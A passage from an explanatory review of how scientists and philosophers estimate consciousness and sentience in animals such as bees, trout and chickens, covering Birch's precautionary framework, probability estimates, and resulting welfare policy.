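Birch's own approach relies on the facilitation hypothesis, which is that perceiving a stimulus consciously rather than unconsciously makes several abilities involving that stimulus easier to use, other things being equal. He compares these abilities to the symptoms of a disease, which are stronger evidence when more of them occur together, and doesn't claim that they are sufficient for consciousness. He suggests three abilities to look for.

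One is trace conditioning, in which an animal learns to connect two events separated by a gap. In experiments by Robert Clark and Larry Squire, people heard a tone and, about a second after it ended, felt a puff of air in the eye. They learned to blink at the right moment only if they were aware of how the tone and the puff were related. When the two overlapped, people could learn to blink without this awareness. Two later studies confirmed that learning across the gap requires awareness, but one of them found that awareness also helps when the events overlap.

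Another is rapid reversal learning. In a 2018 study by Eoin Travers, Chris Frith and Nicholas Shea, arrowheads appeared before a target on one side of a screen. The arrowheads influenced people's responses whether or not people consciously saw them. But only people who consciously saw the arrowheads learned within 100 trials which side the arrowheads predicted, and adjusted when the experimenters reversed the rule.

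The third is learning that connects different senses. Seeing a speaker's lips can change which speech sound people hear, but in one experiment this effect vanished when the experimenters prevented people from consciously seeing the lips. A later study reported that people could learn connections between sights and sounds without being conscious of either. Birch suspects that some participants in that study consciously heard a sound without recognising it as a name, and he considers the evidence inconclusive.

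Finding all three abilities in an animal wouldn't be enough to show that it is conscious, because it might do unconsciously what humans do consciously. Birch therefore proposes using masking and similar procedures on animals. If masking a stimulus prevents a bee from learning across a gap in time, learning across the senses and rapid reversal learning, but leaves simpler learning intact, the bee shows the same pattern as humans. This would be evidence both that the mask makes the stimulus unconscious and that the three abilities depend on consciousness.

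A mask also weakens the signal, so demanding kinds of learning might fail first only because they need a stronger signal. This might have happened when Ben-Haim and colleagues showed monkeys stars very briefly. To rule this out, experimenters would have to show that weakening the signal in other ways doesn't produce the same pattern.

Honey bees could connect an odour with sugar that arrived about five seconds later, but there was no sign that they learned the length of the gap. In a separate study, bumblebees waited longer before trying to feed when the next reward was due after 36 seconds than when it was due after 6 or 12. When the rewarded and unrewarded stimuli are swapped, bees learn the change in far fewer than 100 trials. Bumblebees that had learned to associate a cross-shaped pattern of scent with a reward later preferred crosses they could see. When Birch reviewed the evidence on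 bees, nobody had tested whether masking affects these abilities. He concluded that the case for consciousness in bees was growing but still some way from complete.

Gottlieb (2024), in *Unlimited Associative Learning and the Theory-Light Approach to Non-human Consciousness*, argues that the theory-light approach depends on theory more than it seems to. Theorists could all agree that consciousness facilitates some abilities but disagree about which ones. He argues that trace conditioning is clearly evidence of consciousness on only a few theories, and he mentions a study in which sleeping people showed a form of it. If each ability counts as evidence only on a different theory, the weight it should get depends on how much we trust that theory.

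Some higher-order theorists may also reject the facilitation hypothesis itself. Birch considers Rosenthal's theory compatible with it, but Gottlieb cites Rosenthal as someone who thinks consciousness may be a by-product of evolution with little use. On that view, a bee could have all three abilities without being conscious, so evidence of them might persuade a workspace theorist but not Rosenthal.

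### Using probabilities instead of verdicts

De Weerd (2024), in *A credence-based theory-heavy approach to non-human consciousness*, replies that Birch's dilemma is a problem only for someone who expects a theory to give a definite answer. A theorist can describe the required mechanism at several levels of detail and assign a probability to each, instead of choosing one sufficient condition. In one of de Weerd's examples, the probability of consciousness is 0.9 for a system with a workspace very like the human one and 0.2 for a system that merely shares information widely. The theorist can then make an estimate without first solving the specificity problem, the difficulty of deciding which details matter.

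The theorist still has to choose these numbers, and human evidence gives much less guidance about the 0.2 than about the 0.9. De Weerd suggests some ways to adjust them. For example, if a person with brain damage lacks part of the workspace but still reports experiences, that part is probably unnecessary, so the probability for simpler workspaces should rise. The three abilities that Birch proposes could provide similar evidence from animals. The dilemma still makes the estimate uncertain, but a theorist can make one without resolving the dilemma first.

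De Weerd also discusses what to conclude when an animal lacks a marker of consciousness. Many researchers accept some version of what he calls the asymmetry thesis, on which finding a marker can raise our confidence but failing to find it shouldn't lower it. Taken literally, this conflicts with the rules of probability, but the loss of confidence can be very small. Suppose the probability that a species is conscious starts at 50%, and compare two markers:

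| Conscious species with the marker | Other species with the marker | Probability if the species has it | Probability if the species lacks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 91% | 48% |
| 95% | 50% | 66% | 9% |

Lacking the marker in the first row is only weak evidence against consciousness, because most conscious species lack it too, while lacking the one in the second row is strong evidence. Brian Key treats certain brain structures as a marker of the second kind when he argues that fish don't feel pain because they lack them. His critics reply that other structures might do the same job, so many conscious species could lack the ones Key describes. The calculation for each row applies only if researchers have looked for the marker and found it absent. If nobody has looked, the probability should stay at 50%.

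### Averaging over theories

De Weerd mostly considers one theory at a time, but suggests combining the predictions of several when we don't have much confidence in any of them. The philosopher David Chalmers proposes a similar method, which he calls a theory-balanced approach. The simplest way to combine the predictions is to take a weighted average. For each theory, we multiply our credence in it, meaning how likely we think it is to be true, by the chance that the animal meets that theory's requirement, and then we add the results. This assumes that exactly one of the theories is true and that its requirement is both necessary and sufficient for consciousness.

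Here is an invented example. The sensory theory is a first-order theory that requires only a certain kind of sensory processing.

| Theory | Credence | Chance that the animal meets the requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensory theory | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| Global workspace theory | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.12 |
| Higher-order theory | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.405 |

The animal has a 40.5% probability of being conscious, and two thirds of that comes from the sensory theory. The chance of 0.05 might be reasonable if the higher-order theory requires thoughts about one's own mind. If it requires only a simple monitor, the chance might be 0.5. The total then becomes:

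- 0.27 + 0.12 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.54

This raises the estimate by a third. For someone certain that the higher-order theory is true, it raises the estimate tenfold, from 0.05 to 0.5. So Birch's point about PRM matters most to people who favour higher-order theories.

How demanding the higher-order theory's requirement is also affects how much the choice between the two families matters. If someone moves 0.2 of their credence from the sensory theory to the higher-order theory, the estimate falls from 0.405 to 0.235 with the demanding requirement, but only from 0.54 to 0.46 with the easier one.

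Putting all higher-order theories on one line hides these differences. Someone who splits the 0.3 equally between higher-order thought theory, with a chance of 0.05, and PRM, with a chance of 0.5, gets a total of about 0.47. A theory therefore needs its own line if its requirements differ much from the others'.

The credences are hard to justify. Chalmers suggests surveying researchers to identify the leading theories, but a survey would measure a theory's popularity as well as the evidence for it. The true theory might also be one that nobody has thought of. If we reserve 0.2 of our credence for that possibility and reduce the other credences in proportion, the known theories contribute 0.324. The total could then be anything from 0.324 to 0.524, depending on how likely the animal is to meet the unknown theory's requirement.

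Averaging also assumes there is a fact about whether the animal is conscious. If Carruthers is right that there may be no such fact, the workspace line in the table can't be the probability that the animal is conscious. De Weerd mentions another possibility, that the theories explain different aspects of consciousness and don't conflict. It would then make more sense to report a separate result for each aspect than to combine them.

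### Published estimates

Luke Muehlhauser's *2017 Report on Consciousness and Moral Patienthood*, written for the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), gives an early set of probabilities that different animals are conscious. Muehlhauser found none of the existing theories satisfying, so he chose the probabilities by intuition instead of averaging over theories. On reflection, he identified four factors that had influenced him: how long ago the species' ancestors separated from ours, how similar its brain is to a human brain, how sophisticated its behaviour seems, and how many neurons it has.

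He had hoped to find a reason for his probabilities to drop sharply somewhere among animals with nervous systems, such as between those with and without a cortex. He found no compelling reason, so the probabilities decline gradually. He calls them "made-up" and doubts that they are well calibrated, but thinks that giving numbers makes it easier for others to disagree productively.

Theories influenced these numbers only indirectly. Muehlhauser gave weight to sophisticated behaviour partly because animals that show it would count as conscious on more theories. He was also more sympathetic to higher-order theories than to first-order ones. He accepted the conventional view that consciousness should be rarer if higher-order theories are true, because they tend to require the same processing as first-order theories plus something extra.

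This reasoning works when a higher-order theory adds something to the first-order theory we compare it with, as PRM does to Tye's. It doesn't work for PRM and workspace theory, because PRM doesn't require global broadcasting. Muehlhauser was writing five years before Lau's book on PRM, but he did think that dividing theories into two families was a very limiting way to discuss the question.

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, has produced newer estimates of the probability of sentience for 18 kinds of animal. Duffy, in *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions*, describes three main steps:

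1. Duffy combined the estimates that three researchers had made in 2019, giving each equal weight, to get a starting probability for each animal. Rethink Priorities had published these as personal opinions and took no official position on the probabilities.
2. Contractors judged how likely each animal was to have various abilities relevant to sentience, such as finding its way through an unfamiliar area. A program turned these judgements into probabilities and simulated each animal 10,000 times, with each ability present in some simulations and absent in others.
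3. The program compared each animal's total score with a score for unconscious processes in humans. If the animal's score was higher, its probability of sentience rose, and if it was lower, the probability fell.

The last step resembles Birch's reasoning. An ability that humans can use unconsciously, such as simple conditioning, is weak evidence that an animal is sentient.

The table compares the two sets of estimates. The Rethink Priorities figures are medians, and the range runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

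| Animal | Muehlhauser | Rethink Priorities, starting probability | Rethink Priorities, final probability | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees | 85% | | | |
| Cows | 75% | 86% | 95% | 71–99% |
| Chickens | 70% | 82% | 90% | 63–99% |
| Octopuses | | 73% | 78% | 44–99% |
| Trout (Muehlhauser), salmon (Rethink Priorities) | 60% | 31% | 33% | 8–91% |
| Bees | | 41% | 42% | 4–91% |
| Fruit flies | 10% | 31% | 33% | 7–92% |
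| Crabs | 7% | 31% | 31% | 8–85% |

The final probabilities stay close to the starting ones, partly because Duffy's formula uses an exponent of one quarter to limit how far the evidence can move them. Duffy calls this choice somewhat arbitrary. The results therefore depend heavily on the starting probabilities, which came from the opinions of three people in 2019.

The three researchers hadn't estimated a probability for salmon, so Duffy used their estimates for crabs. The low figure for salmon is therefore poor evidence against Muehlhauser's estimate of 60% for trout. The program also treated an ability as absent if the contractors judged it "unknown", which lowers the estimates for animals that few people have studied.

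None of Duffy's steps assigns weights to theories of consciousness, so theories can affect the results only through the researchers' original opinions and the choice of abilities to count. A total score for abilities doesn't show whether a salmon has thoughts about its own perceptions, which matters on Rosenthal's theory, or whether it has a discriminator, which matters on PRM. So neither set of estimates shows how the numbers would change if PRM replaced higher-order thought theory as the leading higher-order view. To find out, researchers would have to estimate separately how likely each species is to meet each theory's requirements.

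### Convenient theories

Mazor thinks the theories themselves deserve suspicion, since research on consciousness risks becoming a "marketplace of rationalizations" in which theories do well because they justify what people already do. Most people don't want to think of themselves as harming conscious beings, so they have a motive to deny that the animals they eat are conscious. People also want to believe they will live a long time, but evidence limits what scientists can tell them about life expectancy. Mazor thinks no evidence can prove that a fish does or doesn't have experiences, so a convenient theory of consciousness meets much less resistance.

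Mazor cites an experiment in which people attributed fewer mental capacities to cows and sheep if they expected to eat meat afterwards than if they expected to eat fruit. He also quotes Descartes, who believed that animals were unconscious machines and noted that this view cleared people of any suspicion of crime when they ate animals. Mazor thinks Fleming and Michel's conclusion about fish has a similar appeal, especially to people who like seafood. His argument is about which theories journals, funders and other scientists reward, and he doesn't accuse Fleming and Michel of bad faith. He also allows that there may be good reasons to accept a convenient theory.

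A convenient theory can be true, so we still have to examine the arguments for it. Some of Fleming and Michel's premises can be tested, such as how far fish can see and how long they combine visual information. Muehlhauser suggests that experts may also be biased in the other direction, toward believing that many animals are conscious, because people who doubt this are unlikely to spend their careers studying the question.

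The experiment on meat shows that convenience can affect what people believe about animals, but it does not show how much convenience has affected scientific theories. Theorists could guard against this bias by stating exactly what their theory requires before anyone checks which species meet the requirement. That would make it harder to adjust the theory to fit a preferred answer about fish.

### Assuming that all animals are conscious

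Kristin Andrews proposed in 2024 that researchers start by assuming all animals are conscious, and study how they are conscious instead of which ones are. Researchers took the same approach to human consciousness, which they studied without waiting for proof that other people are conscious. The proposal would let them study worms and snails without first settling which theory is true.

According to Gottlieb, Andrews distinguishes initial markers of consciousness from derived ones. We recognise initial markers, such as having senses, without relying on a theory. Derived markers, such as trace conditioning, come from later research. Gottlieb objects that having senses is weak evidence of consciousness on its own, because decades of experiments show that perception can be unconscious. He thinks initial markers are useful partly because they lead researchers to more precise ones, which depend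 more on theory.

We would also need to know what evidence could overturn the assumption. De Weerd thinks theories have an advantage here because a theorist can specify what consciousness does and which structures it needs, and then identify animals that lack those structures. But this works only if consciousness does the same thing in other species as it does in humans.

Studying how animals are conscious also requires some theory. Suppose a crow uses what it sees for many purposes, while a worm uses what it smells only to steer. A workspace theorist might conclude from this that the worm isn't conscious at all, but a sensory theorist might think the difference is irrelevant to whether the worm has experiences. Assuming that both animals are conscious doesn't tell us which theorist is right.

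The assumption is easier to defend as a way of choosing what to study than as an estimate of probability. A biologist could assume that *C. elegans* is conscious when designing an experiment and still think it probably isn't. Duffy's average estimate for the worm is about 7%.

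## What follows for animal welfare and moral consideration?

To decide how to treat the worm *C. elegans*, we need more than an estimate that it has a 7% chance of being conscious. We also need to know whether any of its experiences feel good or bad, since an animal might be conscious without ever suffering, and how much its interests should count beside those of other animals. In his report for Coefficient Giving, Muehlhauser imagines a donor who could greatly improve the lives of 10,000 rainbow trout, 1,000 pigs or 100 adult humans for the same money. Even a donor who was certain that all of them can suffer would have to decide how much weight to give each trout relative to a pig or a human.

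### From conscious sight to felt pain

Philosophers call experiences that feel good or bad "valenced", and an animal could in principle be conscious without having any such experiences. The philosopher Andrew Lee imagines an animal that experiences only slight brightness, which is neither pleasant nor unpleasant. A theory of conscious vision might imply that this animal is conscious, but not that anything could go well or badly for it.

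Birch observes that many scientists who study consciousness concentrate on vision and rarely think about emotion, and that many who study emotion rarely think about consciousness. Much of the evidence for global workspace theory and perceptual reality monitoring theory (PRM) comes from experiments on sight, so we can't assume that it applies to pain.

It is also possible to feel pain without being bothered by it. In *Sympathy and subjectivity* (1999), Carruthers describes two pain pathways in the human nervous system. A fast one lets us locate a pain and tell what kind it is. A slower one leads mainly to the limbic system and makes us want the pain to stop. Some types of morphine suppress only the slower pathway, and patients who take them say that the pain feels the same but no longer bothers them. So a theory could explain how we become conscious of a pain's location and sharpness without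 explaining why it bothers us, which is what matters most for welfare.

Researchers can measure much of an animal's emotion without knowing whether the animal feels it. Paul and colleagues treat an emotion as a loosely coordinated set of changes in feeling, thinking, readiness to act, expression and physiology. In the irritant experiments, trout showed changes in behaviour and physiology that morphine eased. This is good evidence that trout have a state that functions much like pain, but weaker evidence that they feel it.

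One could extend PRM to pain by starting with the sensory part. Nerve endings that respond to damage sometimes fire without it, and people can remember or dread pain. A monitor could help the brain distinguish these cases from present damage. Pain in a missing hand might then occur because the monitor wrongly marks signals as coming from that hand. On this account, a trout would consciously feel something in its lip if its monitor marked a signal from the lip as a reliable sign of present damage and passed the belief-forming system a pointer to that signal.

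It is harder to see how the monitor could contribute to unpleasantness, which isn't obviously a claim about the world that could be reliable or unreliable. Patients on morphine can know that an injury is bad for them and still not mind the pain, which counts against treating unpleasantness as a representation that the damage is bad for the body, as a defender of PRM might. For pain to be unpleasant, the marked signal might instead have to reach the systems that set the animal's goals, so that the animal wants the pain to stop as well as believing that it is hurt. Unpleasantness would then depend on more than the monitor, and finding a monitor in a trout would show at most that its injury feels like something.

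Joseph LeDoux, who has developed a higher-order theory of emotion, now allows that many animals may have a basic kind of consciousness that doesn't require the brain areas needed for more reflective kinds. Fleming and Michel leave open whether fish that see nothing consciously might still feel pain, and PRM as it stands can't settle the question.

### Using a theory to leave animals out

On the demanding theory Carruthers held at the time of *Brute Experience* (1989), an experience is conscious only if its subject can consciously think about it, and a conscious thought is one that the subject can think about in turn. He took it as uncontroversial that dogs, cats, sheep, cattle, pigs and chickens can't do this, let alone fish, and concluded that all their pains are unconscious.

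Carruthers imagined a woman called Mary who never consciously feels pain in her legs. If someone sticks pins in her feet, she groans and tries to make them stop, but she sincerely says that she feels nothing. If Mary injured her legs in an accident and screamed louder than the other victims, Carruthers thought a doctor should still treat the others first, because they would be suffering and she wouldn't. He thought animals were in Mary's position, and called it "morally objectionable" to spend money on relieving their pain when it could go to people. He presumed that babies' pains are unconscious too, but said we should still sympathise with babies because our responses shape the people they will become.

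Few people have gone this far, and Carruthers later withdrew the conclusion. But anyone who combines a higher-order theory with the conventional wisdom can easily reach a milder version. If consciousness requires thoughts about one's own mind, fish and invertebrates almost certainly lack it, so examining each species before excluding it from welfare law seems unnecessary.

If the conventional wisdom is unreliable, a higher-order theorist can't exclude these animals by default. She has to say whether consciousness requires a concept of experience or only a monitor that checks sensory signals, and then look for evidence that trout do or don't meet that requirement. She might still conclude that trout aren't conscious.

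A first-order theorist can't count animals as conscious by default either. Tye and Allen-Hermanson reached opposite conclusions about bees from first-order theories, and global workspace theory might support either conclusion. A campaigner for bees therefore has to defend a particular first-order theory and show that bees meet its requirement.

### Is consciousness what matters?

These arguments affect how we should treat animals only if consciousness matters morally. Many philosophers accept sentientism, the view that a being has moral standing if and only if it is sentient, meaning that it can have good or bad experiences. A being with moral standing has interests that matter for its own sake, not just because they matter to someone else, such as an owner. Birch notes that people reach sentientism from very different starting points, including utilitarianism, Christine Korsgaard's revision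 of Kant and Martha Nussbaum's theory of what lets a creature flourish.

Carruthers argued in 1999 that animals could deserve sympathy even if none of their mental states are conscious. In his view, the most basic harm to a creature's mind is a thwarted desire. His argument has several steps:

- The sensation of pain isn't bad in itself. A pure masochist would welcome some pains for their own sake, and patients on certain types of morphine don't mind theirs. Pain harms the rest of us because we want not to have it.
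- A thwarted desire harms someone only if she believes that she hasn't got what she wanted. Suppose a woman leaves Earth for ever, having paid for a statue of her late husband, and lightning later destroys it. If she can never find out, she isn't harmed.
- The frustration doesn't have to feel like anything. Carruthers imagines Phenumb, a conscious person who feels no disappointment when he fails and no satisfaction when he succeeds. Phenumb still has projects that are important to him, and if he asks for help with one, it seems right to help.
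- A creature can be frustrated without thinking about its own mind. A hungry hen only has to want food and be aware that she isn't eating.

Carruthers also explained why he had been wrong about cases like Mary's. A conscious person naturally disowns a pain that she can't feel, so her lack of concern about it is poor evidence that the pain doesn't matter. But a hen with no conscious states has no conscious point of view from which to disown anything. In a later article, *Suffering without Subjectivity*, Carruthers argues that such animals could literally suffer.

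The case of Phenumb supports this less strongly than it seems to. He sees, hears and thinks consciously, and lacks only the feelings that usually come with success and failure. We may sympathise with him because he is conscious in these other ways. Carruthers replies that the harm lies in the frustration of Phenumb's desire, and that his awareness of the desire adds nothing to it. But to test whether consciousness matters, we should consider something that has goals and no experiences at all. Muehlhauser doesn't care whether a chess computer wins its matches, assuming it isn't conscious, and he isn't sure he would care about the preferences of an unconscious fish.

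Carruthers says that patients given morphine feel the same pain but no longer want it to stop. A sentientist can also reply that unpleasantness is itself a feeling, and that morphine removes it while leaving the rest of the pain unchanged. If so, the patients' pain loses its badness along with one part of how it feels.

In his 2019 book, Carruthers makes a more modest claim. According to Simon, he argues only that some reasonable accounts of why pain is bad don't depend on consciousness. One is a form of utilitarianism that aims to satisfy preferences, whether or not anyone feels them. Carruthers accepts that utilitarians who care only about pleasure and pain could also be reasonable. But since he thinks there may be no fact about whether an animal is conscious, these utilitarians would have to accept that there may be no fact about whether its pain is bad. Simon asks why Carruthers doesn't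 go further. If cognitive scientists have nothing left to discover once they know how an animal's mind works, Simon sees no clear reason for moral philosophers to keep asking which of its mechanisms is consciousness. In *Why We Must Care About Animal Consciousness*, Barcellos rejects the claim that there is no fact of the matter and calls Carruthers's position nihilism.

Nicolas Delon and colleagues have proposed that agency is enough for moral standing, even without sentience. An agent acts on goals that it represents, as an insect does when it flies to a place where it expects food. A robotic vacuum cleaner might also be an agent by this definition. Birch argues that some number of vacuum cleaners with frustrated goals would therefore outweigh the agony of a dog, unless the interests of sentient beings take absolute priority. Giving them that priority makes the view very close to sentientism.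 A trout would have some standing as an agent, but we would still need to know whether it is sentient to decide how much to do for it.

Birch departs slightly from sentientism. He considers a being that thinks and perceives consciously but never feels good or bad, like an extreme version of the Vulcans in *Star Trek*. It seems wrong to destroy such a being for no reason, because it can reflect on its goals and endorse them. Destroying an animal that experiences only slight brightness wouldn't seem wrong in the same way. Birch concludes that moral standing requires consciousness and some way of experiencing whether things are going well or badly. For animals that can't reflect on their goals, that usually means feeling good or bad.

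### Birch's precautionary framework

Birch pointed out in *Precautionary Principle* that the common advice to give animals the benefit of the doubt leaves the burden of proof unclear. His fullest answer, in *The Edge of Sentience*, starts from a duty to avoid causing gratuitous suffering, which he thinks every reasonable ethical and religious tradition accepts. Even Kant, who denied that we owe anything to animals themselves, thought that someone who tortures a dog violates a duty to himself. Suffering is gratuitous if nothing could justify the activity that causes it, or if the people responsible don't take proportionate steps to prevent it.

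To apply this duty to animals whose sentience is uncertain, Birch introduces the idea of a sentience candidate. An animal is a candidate if the evidence implies a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and is rich enough to help us identify risks to its welfare and design precautions. An animal is an investigation priority if the evidence isn't yet good enough but further research could plausibly make it a candidate, and people affect it in ways that might then call for precautions. Birch (2025) argues in *Précis of The Edge of Sentience* that we should ask which of these descriptions fits an animal instead of asking "Is it sentient?"

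Theories help to determine what counts as realistic. Birch wants policymakers to take all five of his bands of theories seriously, but he sets aside more extreme views, such as those that require language or allow a spinal cord to be sentient on its own. His classification of animals is:

| Status | Animals |
|---|---|
| Sentience candidates | All adult vertebrates; octopuses, squid and cuttlefish; crabs, lobsters and their closer relatives; adult insects |
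| Investigation priorities | Prawns of the suborder Dendrobranchiata; insect larvae; spiders; snails and other gastropods; nematode worms |

Trout are candidates because they have a midbrain and the midbrain theories might be true. Someone who accepts Fleming and Michel's argument that most fish lack conscious vision would still have to treat trout as candidates, unless she could also rule out the midbrain theories. So this part of the framework depends little on whether PRM includes more animals than global workspace theory.

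When an animal is a candidate, we are obliged to consider what protection would be proportionate, but the animal isn't entitled to any particular measure. Birch would give that decision to panels of ordinary citizens, advised by experts. A panel would ask whether a measure is permissible in principle, reduces the risk enough, imposes no more burden than is reasonably necessary, and is consistent with how we treat similar cases. Any difference between the protection of vertebrates and invertebrates, for instance, would have to be supported by evidence. Birch's proposals include banning octopus farms and slaughter methods that needlessly prolong suffering, such as boiling animals alive without stunning them. A cook who doubts that crabs feel anything would still have to follow such a rule.

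The phrase "realistic possibility" leaves room for disagreement. UK officials often use a scale on which it applies only to probabilities of at least 40%. On that scale, Duffy's 33% estimate for salmon would make their sentience "unlikely". Birch thinks 40% is too high a bar and says that a candidate needn't be likely to be sentient. But he gives no figure of his own, so two people could accept his definition and still disagree about a species for which there is little evidence.

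### Weighting by probability

Another approach is to multiply the number of animals a measure would help by the probability that they are sentient, the benefit to each if they are, and the weight we give their interests. This ranks measures, which Birch's framework doesn't do.

Alison Mood and colleagues estimated in 2023 that fish farms killed between 78 and 171 billion fish in 2019, with a midpoint of about 124 billion. People killed about 72 billion chickens for food that year, according to figures from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. Suppose a charity can pay for better stunning before slaughter for either 1% of the fish or 1% of the chickens, at the same cost. If each sentient animal benefits equally and we give fish and chickens equal weight, the charity must choose between 1.24 billion fish and 720 million chickens.

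The published estimates of sentience and consciousness lead to opposite choices:

| Source of the probabilities | Fish | Chickens | Expected number of fish helped | Expected number of chickens helped | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities | 33% | 90% | 409 million | 648 million | Chickens |
| Muehlhauser | 60% | 70% | 744 million | 504 million | Fish |

The figures for fish are estimates for salmon and trout, but most farmed fish belong to other species. The number of fish is also uncertain. If the true number is at the bottom of Mood's range, 1% of it is 780 million. Multiplying that by a probability of 60% gives 468 million, so chickens come first even with Muehlhauser's figures.

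With the midpoint, fish come first if their probability of sentience is more than 58% of the chickens', because 72 ÷ 124 = 0.58. A new theory changes the priority only if it moves this ratio across 58%. Someone who replaced higher-order thought theory with PRM might raise her estimates for both animals, and fish could move ahead if their estimate rose by a larger proportion. But on Fleming and Michel's version of PRM, chickens are much more likely to be sentient than open-water fish, so switching to it would strengthen the case for helping chickens.

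Even a low probability of sentience can matter when the number of animals is large. Mood and Phil Brooke estimated that fisheries caught an average of 1.1 to 2.2 trillion wild fish a year from 2000 to 2019. If each had only a 5% chance of being sentient, the expected number of sentient fish would be 55 to 110 billion a year, compared with about 65 billion chickens at a probability of 90%. But a charity may have no affordable way to improve how wild fish die, so they shouldn't necessarily get most of the money.

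The same arithmetic can produce results that few people would accept. Johan van den Hoogen and colleagues estimated in 2019 that the world's topsoil contains about 440 quintillion nematodes. If every species of nematode had the 7% chance of sentience that Duffy gives *C. elegans*, we should expect about 31 quintillion sentient worms, and their interests could outweigh everyone else's unless we gave each worm almost no weight. Birch avoids this result by classing nematodes as an investigation priority until there is enough evidence to design precautions for them.

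The weights are at least as hard to justify as the probabilities. On Muehlhauser's figures, chickens would take priority over fish if we gave a fish's interests less than about two thirds the weight of a chicken's. Birch doubts that we can defend any such number. He asks whether a year of well-being for a dog should be worth the same as a year for a human, or seven times as much, and finds no good reason to prefer any one rule for comparing species. He also worries that experts who choose the weights will impose their own values on everyone else. A citizens' panel avoids that problem, but its members would still have to decide how much chickens and fish matter when there isn't enough money for both.

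The two approaches can also work together. A government could use precaution to set minimum standards for every candidate, while a charity with a fixed budget could use probabilities to decide where to start. A charity that most wants to avoid wasting money on animals that feel nothing has a reason to choose chickens, while one more worried about ignoring suffering on a huge scale has a reason to choose fish. Zuradzki, in a 2026 commentary on Birch's book, asks for a clearer distinction between kinds of risk aversion, because different kinds support different policies. He also thinks Birch needs to justify separately, in each area, his view that overlooking sentience is worse than attributing it where it is absent.

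### What policymakers have done

In 2021 Birch and colleagues at the London School of Economics (LSE) reviewed more than 300 studies for the UK government, which wanted to know whether a planned law on animal sentience should cover cephalopods, such as octopuses, and decapods, such as crabs. They used eight criteria, four concerning the nervous system and four concerning behaviour, as Fischer, Gottlieb and colleagues (2025), in *Defending and refining the Birch et al. (2021) precautionary framework*, explain:

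- The animal has receptors that respond to damage.
- It has brain regions that combine information from different sources.
- The receptors are connected to those regions.
- Painkillers or anaesthetics change its response to injury.
- It weighs avoiding harm against getting a reward.
- It protects or tends the part of its body that is hurt.
- It learns to avoid harm in ways that go beyond simple habituation.
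- It seeks out painkillers when injured.

The reviewers found very strong evidence of sentience in octopuses and strong evidence in true crabs. They found few studies of many other species, but didn't treat this lack of evidence as a sign that those species aren't sentient. They recommended that the law cover all cephalopods and decapods.

None of the eight criteria requires a global workspace, a reality monitor or thoughts about one's own mind. The two criteria about brain regions that combine information loosely fit several theories but favour none. The review is therefore useful to people who disagree about theory, but it won't persuade all of them. Rosenthal, for example, denies that behaviour alone can reveal consciousness, so he could accept every finding about octopuses and still ask whether they are aware of their own pain.

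The government took the advice, and the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 covers all vertebrates other than humans, all cephalopods and all decapods. The Act set up a committee that can report on whether ministers have properly considered how a policy might affect these animals' welfare, and ministers have to respond to Parliament. The Act doesn't ban any way of treating them. It doesn't define sentience or refer to a theory of it, so Parliament included crabs without deciding what makes a state conscious.

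The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, which Birch helped to organise in 2024, doesn't depend on a theory either. Besides making claims about which animals may be conscious, its signatories agreed that it is irresponsible to ignore a realistic possibility of consciousness in decisions that affect an animal. This is very close to Birch's principle about sentience candidates. A higher-order theorist who thinks fish are probably not conscious could still sign the declaration, as long as she accepted that she might be wrong.

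Governments have since moved from recognising sentience to regulating particular practices. A California law banning octopus farming and the sale of farmed octopus took effect in January 2025. That December, the UK government said in its animal welfare strategy for England that boiling decapods alive isn't an acceptable way to kill them. Both decisions are consistent with Birch's proposals, and officials could make them without choosing between first-order and higher-order theories.

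In *Dimensional welfare beyond pain* (2026), Willa Lane and Nicola Clayton argue that legal protection should cover other aspects of experience as well as pain. They would use the LSE criteria to establish that an animal's welfare is at stake, then describe its experience along five dimensions, including how much detail it perceives and how integrated its experience is over time. Theories based on vision research may be more useful for describing these dimensions than they have been for pain. For instance, if an octopus consciously sees its surroundings in detail, a bare tank might be bad for it even if it is not in pain.
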